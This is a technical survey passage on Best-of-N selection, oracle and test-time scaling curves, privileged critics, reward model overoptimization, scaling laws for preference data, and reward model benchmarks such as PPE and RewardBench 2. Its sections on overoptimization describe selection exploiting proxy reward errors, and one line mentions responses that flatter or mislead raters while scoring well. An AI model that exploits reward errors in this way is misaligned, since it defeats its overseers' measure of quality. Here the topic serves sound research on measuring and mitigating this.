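Here r is the probability that the judge picks a correct candidate when the pool contains one, and it is the only factor that depends on the judge. The value for a whole benchmark is the average of the product over problems, which generally differs from the product of the two averages. A perfect key sets r to 1 at every N, so the curve becomes the coverage curve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that, as N grows, this curve approaches the share of prompts on which the policy has any chance of success.

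Two critics that both use a perfect answer key correctly will capture 100% of the available gain, even if one of them would choose badly without it. Critics that make only a few mistakes with the key are almost as hard to tell apart, because they all score close to the maximum. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, gave a judge the reference answer and had it choose among 80 responses to each competition problem. The judge reached 89.17%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct response, was 91.67%, so even a flawless judge could have done only 2.5 points better. They plot the result as a diagnostic and state that it isn't an inference-time result.

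A low captured share against such an oracle doesn't prove that the judge is bad. In the guessing example, the judge without the key has a captured share of 0%, and no judge with the same information could do better. *BoSS* (2026) describes the same difficulty in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Part of the gap to the oracle comes from weaknesses that better algorithms could fix, and part comes from the oracle's access to the labels. Separating the two is an open problem.

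*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) suggests how large the unattainable part can be. Its method for deciding which items need more annotation achieved 35–41% of the gain of an oracle that knew each item's true label. It achieved 83–93% of the gain of the same type of predictive model fitted in hindsight to the evaluation data. The hindsight model isn't a strict limit on what a deployable method could achieve either, because it was fitted to the answers. Still, much of the apparent room for improvement seems to have come from randomness that no model could predict.

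### Kinds of privileged information

A critic that has a reference answer can judge an attempt by comparing the two. In a Sudoku experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues, the critic gets the solved grid while the policy gets only the puzzle. Without the solution, a critic would have to solve much of the puzzle itself to tell a good move from a bad one. In other tasks, the reference can be a proof outline or the accepted fix for a software bug.

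Hidden tests are used to grade a program, but the deployed system can't run them. They matter when several candidates pass all the visible tests. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) filtered programs with two visible tests per task. The surviving programs still disagreed on held-out inputs for 45 of 200 tasks under one split of the tests and 42 of 200 under another. On those tasks, the hidden tests give a judge information about the candidates that the visible tests can't.

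An expert's action shows the judge what someone with more information did. For example, a robot may have only a camera, while the expert in the simulator has the exact position of every object. A judge that scores candidate movements by their distance from the expert's movement uses those hidden positions indirectly, though it may also give a low score to a good movement that the expert didn't make.

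Knowledge of the future is a stronger form of privileged information because it includes the effects of luck. *Future-Informed Actor-Critic* (Mokeddem, Lambrechts et al., 2026) trains critics that receive the next twenty states and actions, or the final reward. A critic with this information can rate a candidate highly because it was lucky, as could the oracle that ran each candidate once in the robot simulations of Gao and colleagues.

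Other attempts at the same problem are only partly privileged information. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a critic up to 32 of the policy's attempts at a problem, along with their rewards. A deployed Best-of-N system also has other attempts, since they are the other candidates, but it doesn't have their rewards.

Privileged information is easiest to overlook when the judge saw the labels of the experiment's prompts in training. Such a judge takes no extra input when it runs, so it looks deployable, but its weights may contain the answers to those prompts. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale when a researcher tunes a threshold on the test set. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), a study of image classifiers that choose among altered versions of a picture, avoids this for a rule with only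 two adjustable numbers. It divides the data into five parts and scores the rule on each part using the values that worked best on the other four.

### When the curve does forecast a deployed system

Hariri and colleagues define a test-time scaling curve as the average quality of the output that a complete inference procedure returns, plotted against the procedure's budget. The judge may use anything available at inference time, such as the policy's token probabilities or another model's evaluation, but not the benchmark's gold score.

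The judge must have the same information as in deployment, and the prompts must be new to it and similar to those users will send. A judge that does well on unseen competition problems may do badly on bug reports.

The experimenter has to count the compute used for judging as well as for generating. In an example by Emadi, a team has 12 units of compute per question, each candidate takes 1 unit to generate, and each is right 20% of the time. A weak judge uses 0.1 units per candidate and has an r of 65%, while a strong judge uses 0.8 units and has an r of 95%. With ten candidates each, the weak judge gives an accuracy of 58% and the strong one 85%. But the team only has enough compute for six candidates with the strong judge, which gives 70%. This reduces the strong judge's lead from 27 points to 12, before counting the compute used to train it. The example assumes that r stays the same at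 every N, which may not be true of real judges.

Test-time scaling requires that, at deployment, the policy can generate the candidates and the system can compare them. A pool to which the experimenter has added a reference solution does not meet the first requirement, since the deployed policy might never write that solution. Comparing candidates is harder for agents that act in the world. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the policy proposes four actions, the system carries out each one in a copy of the environment, and a critic scores the resulting states. This raised success from 56.9% with majority voting to 70.4%. The gain is available at deployment only where the environment can be copied, which excludes actions such as sending an email, because an agent cannot send four versions, read the replies, and then take three back.

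Finally, the choice of N can't depend on the gold score. If a researcher draws the curve on the test set and reports its highest point, the test labels have helped to choose N. Sampling until a correct answer appears is worse, because it requires the answer key for every question. Hariri and colleagues allow a rule that stops early, as long as it uses only the candidates generated so far and what the system can learn about them.

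Emadi finds a subtler version of this problem in a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, which varied the computation used on each mathematics problem according to its difficulty. They reported matching the accuracy of ordinary Best-of-N with up to four times less computation. The main comparison used the test set's answer key to sort problems by difficulty. Another version, which a deployed system could run, used a trained verifier instead. But both versions needed 2,048 sampled answers to estimate each problem's difficulty, and they did not count those samples in the computation they reported.

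### Oracles that can be deployed

An oracle curve can be a test-time scaling curve if the gold score needs no privileged information. The clearest case is a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof using only the statement and the proof, both of which the deployed system has. If the task is to prove a given formal statement, a system can generate a thousand attempts and return one that passes, so coverage directly predicts its success rate. The checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches what the user meant.

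Tests that come with a programming problem are equally available, but they check only the behavior they cover. They are a deployable oracle if passing them is the whole task, but just a good deployable judge, like the public tests in Hu's experiment, if hidden tests decide the final grade.

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) drew 128 images per prompt and picked the best using the evaluation reward itself. An operator could run the same selection because their rewards need only the prompt and the image, with no reference picture. Selecting with the evaluation reward normally produces an oracle curve, which is of no direct use to an operator.

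One of their results therefore matters in practice. On GenEval2, which tests whether images contain the requested combinations of objects, the original model scored 0.180 with one image and a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.235. With the best of 128 images, the original model scored 0.685 and the trained version 0.666, so an operator who can generate 128 images per prompt should prefer the original model, at least by this reward.

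The plotted budget leaves out the compute used to score the images. The curve also can't reveal the reward's mistakes, because the same reward both picks the image and grades it. If the reward overrates some kind of bad image, the curve keeps rising as the system finds more of those images.

### Critics that are used only in training

A curve made with privileged information can still measure the quality of a critic that is used only to train a policy. The critic will have that information during training, so testing it without the information would measure a different critic from the one that will be used.

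*Privy to the Foil* (2026) tests how well such a critic ranks partial solutions when it has its privileged information. Given partial solutions from different attempts at the same problem, the critic has to pick the one with the highest value, as estimated from sampled continuations. All of these tests use the training data, which would be a serious flaw in a forecast of deployment but is reasonable here because that is the data the critic has to work on. Better estimates don't guarantee a better policy, however. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in reward at the end of a response and an ordinary critic explained 53%, but the accuracy of the resulting policies never differed by more than 0.9 points on the main validation set.

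There is also a restriction on what a critic may know in training, which comes from how the training uses it. In policy-gradient training, the policy takes an action a in state s and receives a reward R, and the update is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. The baseline b is usually the critic's estimate of the expected reward from that state. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy and shouldn't change their average direction.

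Subtracting a baseline b doesn't bias the policy gradient, as long as b is the same whichever action the policy takes. The average contribution of b is then b times the sum of π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) over all actions. That sum is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The baseline may therefore use any information that is independent of the action, given the state.

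A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the policy writes anything. Separate attempts at the same problem, and their rewards, meet it too. The rest of the response that the critic is scoring doesn't meet it, and neither does that response's reward. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can use any signal that depends only on the state of the environment without biasing the gradient. An expert's action is such a signal, because it doesn't depend on what the policy chose.

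Venkatraman and colleagues correctly call this independence sufficient but not necessary, whereas Manvi and colleagues call it necessary. A critic could receive forbidden information and ignore it. Some violations are harmless even when the information has an effect. GRPO, a common training method, uses the average reward of a group of K responses as the baseline, including the reward of the response it is updating. This only multiplies the update by (K − 1)/K, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

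The condition also applies only to baselines, which are subtracted from the observed reward. The critics in Mokeddem et al. can use information about the future that depends on the action because they estimate the value of the action itself, and training uses this estimate in place of the observed reward. Averaged over the possible futures, the ideal estimate equals the ordinary value of the action, so the gradient stays correct.

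A critic's scores don't have to be independent of the candidates it ranks. Best-of-N compares the scores and never multiplies them by a gradient, so dependence on the candidate introduces no bias. A critic that has seen every candidate's outcome would rank them perfectly and reproduce the oracle curve. The same critic would be useless as a baseline, because its estimate b would equal R for every action, so R − b would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

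Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic by giving it the complete response it was scoring and that response's reward. Its training loss fell to zero. It had learned to repeat the final reward at every token, so on new data its token-by-token values had zero correlation with those of their main critic, which sees only other attempts and their rewards. The main critic's values had a correlation of 0.569 with those of a critic given no extra information, and 0.704 with those of a critic given the reference answer.

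In a Best-of-N comparison on finished responses, the critic that had seen the rewards would have come first. Anyone who uses the curve to choose a critic for training must first check that each critic sees only the information the training method allows, because a critic with disallowed information will look better on the curve.

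## Scaling the reward model and scaling N when the true score is known

Measuring a Best-of-N curve up to very large N takes tens of thousands of true scores per prompt, far more than people can supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treats its score, called the gold score, as the true score. (This Gao is not the one who led the robot study described earlier.) Smaller reward models, called proxies, are trained on the gold model's labels. Best-of-N then selects a response using a proxy, and the gold model scores that response.

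The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. A tenth of the pairs served as a validation set. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

One of the prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on a single prompt are erratic, and at N = 30,000 the proxy selected a passable answer about potholes. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly with N and then falls.

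### The KL axis

Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the policy normally produces. For Best-of-N they calculate it from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, let u be the share of the policy's responses that the judge scores below a given response. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at position u by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses best-of-N picks. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/N, which gives the formula.

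This gives a KL of 0.19 at N = 2, 1.8 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. Past the first few candidates, each doubling of N adds about 0.7. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a companion post, reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL of around 10 before the true score started to fall. Reaching the same KL with best-of-N requires about 60,000 candidates per prompt.

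The 2022 paper treats the formula as exact. The companion post adds the condition that the distribution has no point masses. A language model doesn't satisfy this condition because it can write the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

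The formula is nearly exact when N² × δ is much less than 1, where δ is the probability of the most likely response, because the pool then rarely contains duplicates. At N = 60,000, δ must be far below one in 3.6 billion, which is implausible for a prompt with a two-word answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to more general cases and shows that equality holds if every response has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution.

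The correction hardly matters when comparing judges, because the formula converts N to the same number for every judge, so the axis is just N on a different scale. It does matter when comparing Best-of-N with a trained policy, whose divergence is computed from its actual probabilities.

### The fitted curve

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score from Best-of-N follows

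gain = d × (α − βd)

They chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

The square root is a natural choice because, in the normal model of the earlier section, the oracle's gain divided by d is about 1.3 standard deviations at N = 4, 16 and 64. For a judge that fits this model, the gold score plotted against d would therefore be an almost straight line, with a slope proportional to the judge's correlation with the gold score. Mroueh proves that if a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no optimization method can raise its average by more than a constant times d.

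So α is the slope at the start, and β measures how strongly the curve bends away from the line. The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, but with a slope greater than α. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference in slope as the effect of selecting for noise, and they attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. This explanation of β is an untested expectation, and the rare, enormous errors discussed earlier can also make a curve fall.

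Under the formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The table compares two hypothetical judges, both with α = 1.

| N | d | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The judge with β = 0.2 peaks near N = 1,400. The other judge wouldn't peak until N reached about 200 billion, so its curve would only rise in any real experiment.

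Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a different form, gain = d × (α − β ln d). This form can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than Best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization across methods.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the same shape from theory, using human ratings as the gold score. They study a gentler form of selection than best-of-N, in which each item in a pool gets a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. They prove that for small KL the gain is approximately A × √KL + B × KL, where A is the product of √2, the correlation between the proxy and gold scores, and the standard deviation of the gold score. On human-rated summaries, including the B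 term cut the average prediction error at KL = 0.10 from 0.031 to 0.017.

This supports the 2022 formula only near the origin. Choi and colleagues checked their approximation up to KL = 0.10, and Best-of-N usually exceeds that at N = 2. Only 4 of their 2,101 Best-of-N measurements fell within that range. The evidence for the formula at N = 1,000 and beyond is still how well it fit the 2022 data.

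### Curves in the reward model's size and data

Each curve so far describes a single reward model and has N on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues also plotted α, β or the peak gold score against the reward model's size or the number of training comparisons. Each point in these plots summarizes a whole Best-of-N curve.

With 90,000 training comparisons, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. β fell as the models grew, so selection could go further with larger reward models before the gold score declined. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given size.

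More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

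Larger reward models generally improved faster beyond the threshold but didn't reach it much earlier, a result that contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. It also seems to conflict with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which judges picked among 100 solutions and the gold score was whether the answer was correct. Judges with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than judges with 6 billion before selection beat the ordinary fine-tuned model. But the judge and the policy were normally the same size, so the larger judges also chose from different candidates.

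The curve would be unnecessary if validation loss predicted how well a reward model holds up under best-of-N selection. Gao and colleagues tested this by plotting validation loss against the gold score at N = 1,000 for many combinations of model size and data. They found only weak evidence that reward models with equal loss perform equally well regardless of their size and training data.

The policy's size had less effect than expected, though the comparison covers only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. Both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

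Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and N up to 12,500. Generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. In some runs, they also reversed 25% of the training labels, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

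They then trained five copies of each proxy on the same data with different random seeds. Selecting by the lowest of the five scores eliminated the decline in gold score, with or without label noise. Selecting by the average did not eliminate it when the labels were noisy, since one copy's large overestimate can still give a bad response the highest average. Using five copies added to the gains from a larger proxy or more data.

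### A law for the number of comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, a question the 2022 study had not cleanly resolved. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the policy has 4 billion. The proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000.

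For the evaluation, the policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Each proxy's Best-of-N curve came from these same responses, by the subset averaging described earlier, and its highest point gave the peak gain for that M. For ten versions of the 0.6-billion proxy trained on different amounts of data, the peak gain closely followed

peak gain = a + b × √(ln M)

This fit explained 99.2% of the variance. A straight line in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M only 57.1%, so returns diminish much faster than either line predicts. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000.

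The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. A fit in plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxy, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the square-root fit. The test did favor the square root for both larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. The two functions have nearly the same shape in this range of M, but they would diverge in a large extrapolation. Under the square-root law, going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement already seen, compared with 74% under the plain logarithm.

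The pattern held when the labels were noisy, but the fits were less close. In the noisy runs, the response with the higher gold score was labeled as better only with a probability that depended on the difference in scores, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the square-root law then explained 95.1% of the variance and the plain logarithm 95.4%. Replacing Best-of-N with exponential weighting of the 8,192 responses barely changed the fits.

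The law has a simple theoretical explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses would be suitable for a new prompt, the data say something about roughly 2pM suitable ones, and nobody has grounds for preferring any of the others. Selection can then gain no more than an oracle would by choosing among about 2pM responses. With normally distributed gold scores of standard deviation σ and a limit K on the KL divergence, Aouad and colleagues prove that

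gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of this bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large. The real gold scores were skewed toward low values, not normally distributed, on all four prompts they examined, so the law seems to hold even when the proof's assumption of normal scores does not.

Unlike in the 2022 results, gains from data now follow a regular curve, which emerged once the researchers fitted the peak itself instead of α and β separately. The threshold near 2,000 comparisons also appears specific to the 2022 setup, because the new curve has no obvious flat stretch at the start. However, only two or three of the ten models had so little data.

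The theory also links the two kinds of curve. The KL limit should grow about as fast as ln(pM), so a judge trained on more data can benefit from a larger N. With less data, extra selection reaches the second term of the bound, where it can't raise the gain and may lower it. The fits test the height of the peak but not this rule for its location.

The number of prompts grew in proportion to M, because every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons. A set of 600 comparisons covered two prompts, and a set of 300,000 covered a thousand. The law may therefore describe the benefit of more varied prompts as much as the benefit of more comparisons, and collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might not bring the same gain.

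### Why these curves don't set the budget per query

The proxies in these experiments could be deployed as judges, so their curves in N can help a developer decide how many candidates to generate for each query. A curve in M or in the reward model's size shows how much the judge would improve with more labels or parameters.

*HSRM* (2026), a study of small judges that read a language model's internal states, shows the difference clearly because it keeps N at 8. Raising the number of training problems from 25 to 500 increased accuracy on GSM8K from 83.4% to 86.2%, and the area under the within-problem ROC curve from 0.61 to 0.72. The developer needs to collect the extra labels only once, but would still have to plot accuracy against N to find out whether eight candidates was a sensible number.

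The 2026 law is even less suited to choosing N, because each point is the peak of its own curve and different points may use different values of N. A developer could use the law to estimate how much ten times as many labels would raise the peak, but not whether reaching that peak takes 50 candidates or 5,000.

Curves plotted against model size also leave out the compute needed to run the judge on every query. If compute is proportional to parameter count and the policy has 1.2 billion parameters, generating and scoring one candidate takes about 3.5 times as much compute with a 3-billion-parameter judge as with a 12-million-parameter one. With the same compute, the smaller judge can choose among about 3.5 times as many candidates.

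### When the true judge is itself a model

A gold model makes the experiment feasible by removing one source of error. In practice, a reward model can fail to predict the labels, and the labels can fail to reflect what people want. The experiment leaves out the second problem, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. In their setup, a response that flatters or misleads human raters would count as good if the gold model gave it a high score.

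The gold model is also unusually easy for the proxies to learn. It is a neural network that always gives the same score to the same response, and in the 2022 study it had the same architecture as the proxies. Similar models may make the same errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

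*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much can depend on the gold model. The researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model, then used the judges to train story-writing policies rather than for Best-of-N. Policies trained with judges that gave a verdict directly usually got higher gold scores than those trained with judges that reasoned first, even though the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set.

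The gold model also gave its verdicts directly, and all the models came from one family. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, close to an even split. In one setting with a direct judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

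## Benchmarks that rate reward models by what they pick

Gold-model experiments show how a reward model behaves under selection, but they take thousands of responses per prompt, so a developer choosing among published reward models needs a ready-made test. RewardBench, released in 2024, became the most widely used. It consists of pairs of responses, one labeled better than the other, and mainly measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher.

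Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine how often a reward model picks the correct answer from a larger pool. A response has to outscore every other candidate to be picked, so mistakes that are rare in pairs matter more in larger pools. The three accept-or-reject judges from the theory section all have a pairwise accuracy of 90%, but given one correct answer and three wrong ones, with ties broken at random, they would pick the correct answer 74%, 79% and 85% of the time.

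Frick and colleagues also object that benchmark builders often made the worse response in a pair artificially, by damaging a good answer or changing the prompt to force an error. Such mistakes may look quite different from the ones a policy makes on its own. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the resulting discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

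### Turning the curve into a score

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), scores reward models on the whole Best-of-N curve. Its prompts come from five existing benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four small language models, one each from Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, generated 32 responses to every prompt. After filtering, the benchmark kept 2,555 sets of 32 responses.

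The filter described earlier drops most prompts with fewer than 10% correct responses, partly because a model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning. If only one or two of the 32 responses are correct, they may be lucky guesses, and a good judge could reasonably reject them.

Three numbers summarize each curve:

- The maximum is the highest point at any N up to 32.
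- The error is the expected squared difference between the gold scores of the judge's pick and the best available response, averaged over all N from 1 to 32.
- The end score is the value at N = 32.

The gold scores are all 0 or 1, so squaring has no effect, and the error is the average vertical gap between the oracle curve and the judge's curve. A maximum well above the end score indicates overoptimization. The maximum can't be used as a forecast, because finding the best N requires the answer key.

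Many reward models overoptimized on the coding problems, perhaps because they were poor at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. On pairs with one of each, InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A crude baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored 31%, so the longer program was probably the wrong one in most pairs.

### Which scores predicted a better trained model

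Frick and colleagues also tested whether these numbers predict how well a reward model works in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top choice became the preferred response, and a randomly chosen one became the rejected response. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

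The best of the nine models reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The three curve numbers correlated with these results when averaged over the five subjects, but the area under the ROC curve and pairwise accuracy correlated better. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes. Overall, PPE had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results, while RewardBench, which is also based on pairwise accuracy, correlated negatively with them. RewardBench's weakness therefore seems to come more from the particular pairs it contains than from its use of pairwise accuracy.

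Frick and colleagues suggest that the curve numbers matter less for DPO because it learns from a fixed set of responses, and that they may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Another explanation is statistical: the end score uses only the top-ranked of the 32 responses to each prompt, while the area under the ROC curve uses all 32 and is therefore less noisy.

These results are uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics across many categories, which makes the best metric look better than it is.

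### One winner among several losers

A simpler kind of benchmark uses a single choice instead of a curve. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 14 language models to real users' prompts and had GPT-4 rate them on a five-point scale. Each Best-of-N item consists of a prompt, a winning response and at least two lower-rated losers. The reward model passes only if it prefers the winner to every loser.

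Scores on this test were about 18 points lower on average than on RMB's pairwise test. Most of that drop is expected. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs but at most 33% against two or more losers. GPT-4o ranked 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would beat two losers 66% of the time and three losers 54% of the time. It scored 63.9%. The drop therefore doesn't show that judges are especially weak at selection.

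Better evidence for the format is that it predicts other results. Zhou and colleagues ranked reward models by how well they chose among five responses on outside benchmarks of helpfulness and safety, then compared that ranking with the one from RMB. RMB's Best-of-N items generally predicted the outside ranking better than its pairs did, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. This is compatible with the PPE result, because Zhou and colleagues predicted how well reward models select responses, while Frick and colleagues predicted the outcome of training.

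### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one correct response and three incorrect ones in five of its six domains, so a random pick is right 25% of the time. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because a random pick there was right 50% of the time.

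Judges score lowest on precise instruction following, where a prompt includes a condition such as answering without the letter u. In the published table of top judges, 14 of 21 scored below 50% in this domain. The highest-ranked reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, compared with 98.4% for recognizing on-topic answers and 96.7% for safety. Mathematics was also difficult for many judges. The Skywork model scored 77.6%, well below the 89.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge. A deployed system could often check conditions in instructions with a short program instead, as Malik and colleagues did to label the responses.

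The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This second criterion depends on how far apart the scores are, which matters for training but does not affect Best-of-N selection.

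Malik and colleagues then ran Best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, and each reward model picked one of the 16. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the best predictor, and mathematics was especially informative about performance on mathematics and coding.

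This correlation is strong evidence that a test with four candidates from mixed sources can predict selection from 16 candidates by a single policy. But the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, since many came from the researchers' own training runs with different settings, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the benchmark can separate two strong reward models.

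Malik and colleagues call the experiment inference-time scaling, another name for test-time scaling. The label is defensible because the reward models saw only the prompt and the response, which a deployed system also has. The answer keys served only to grade the picks. Each result therefore fairly predicts how a system combining this policy with that reward model would perform, provided the reward model didn't see the evaluation's answers in training. The results cover only N = 16, so they don't show how performance scales with N. The label wouldn't suit the benchmark itself, because some of its incorrect responses came from models that had been told to make subtle mistakes.

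*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "test-time scaling" in the same way. Its benchmark has 8,576 best-of-4 items about ten cultures. The benchmark's ranking of 20 reward models correlated strongly with how well those models picked from 16 responses to other questions about culture.

The two studies disagree on how well benchmark scores predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train their policy by reinforcement learning. Their benchmark identified the poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies as long as they suited the policy. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy's often failed to improve it at all, even when they had top benchmark scores and picked well in Best-of-N. Zhang and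 colleagues also trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models, and scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in the results. Their training algorithm, prompts and evaluations all differed from those of Malik and colleagues, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

### Good correlation and poor picks

Benchmarks like these are less common for language models used as judges. Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge looked acceptable by this measure, with a correlation of 0.47, but its captured share was only 21.0%, and it picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time.

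Landesberg illustrates the problem with four candidates whose gold scores are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system has to choose at random, for an expected gold score of about 0.74. The oracle gets 0.90. The judge's captured share is zero because it does no better than random choice. Its overall correlation with the gold scores can still be high if its tied scores are roughly right for each prompt.

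The judge's real scores had far more ties than the gold scores, which tied only 16% of pairs. Selection depends on the top score, which at least two candidates shared on 99% of prompts.

Landesberg's main remedy is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%. The most telling cases are the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied although the gold scores differed. The judge now chose a winner in 97.9% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. It had evidently been able to tell many of these responses apart, but its scores did not show it. (The 61.2% is somewhat flattering, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.)

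The remedy did not carry over to a complete comparison of four candidates, which takes six head-to-head judgements per prompt.

| Judge | Prompts | Captured share, separate scores | Captured share, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's share is so far above its 21.0% in the main study that the two settings can't be very similar. Still, the result is a good reason to test head-to-head judging on the intended task before spending the extra tokens.

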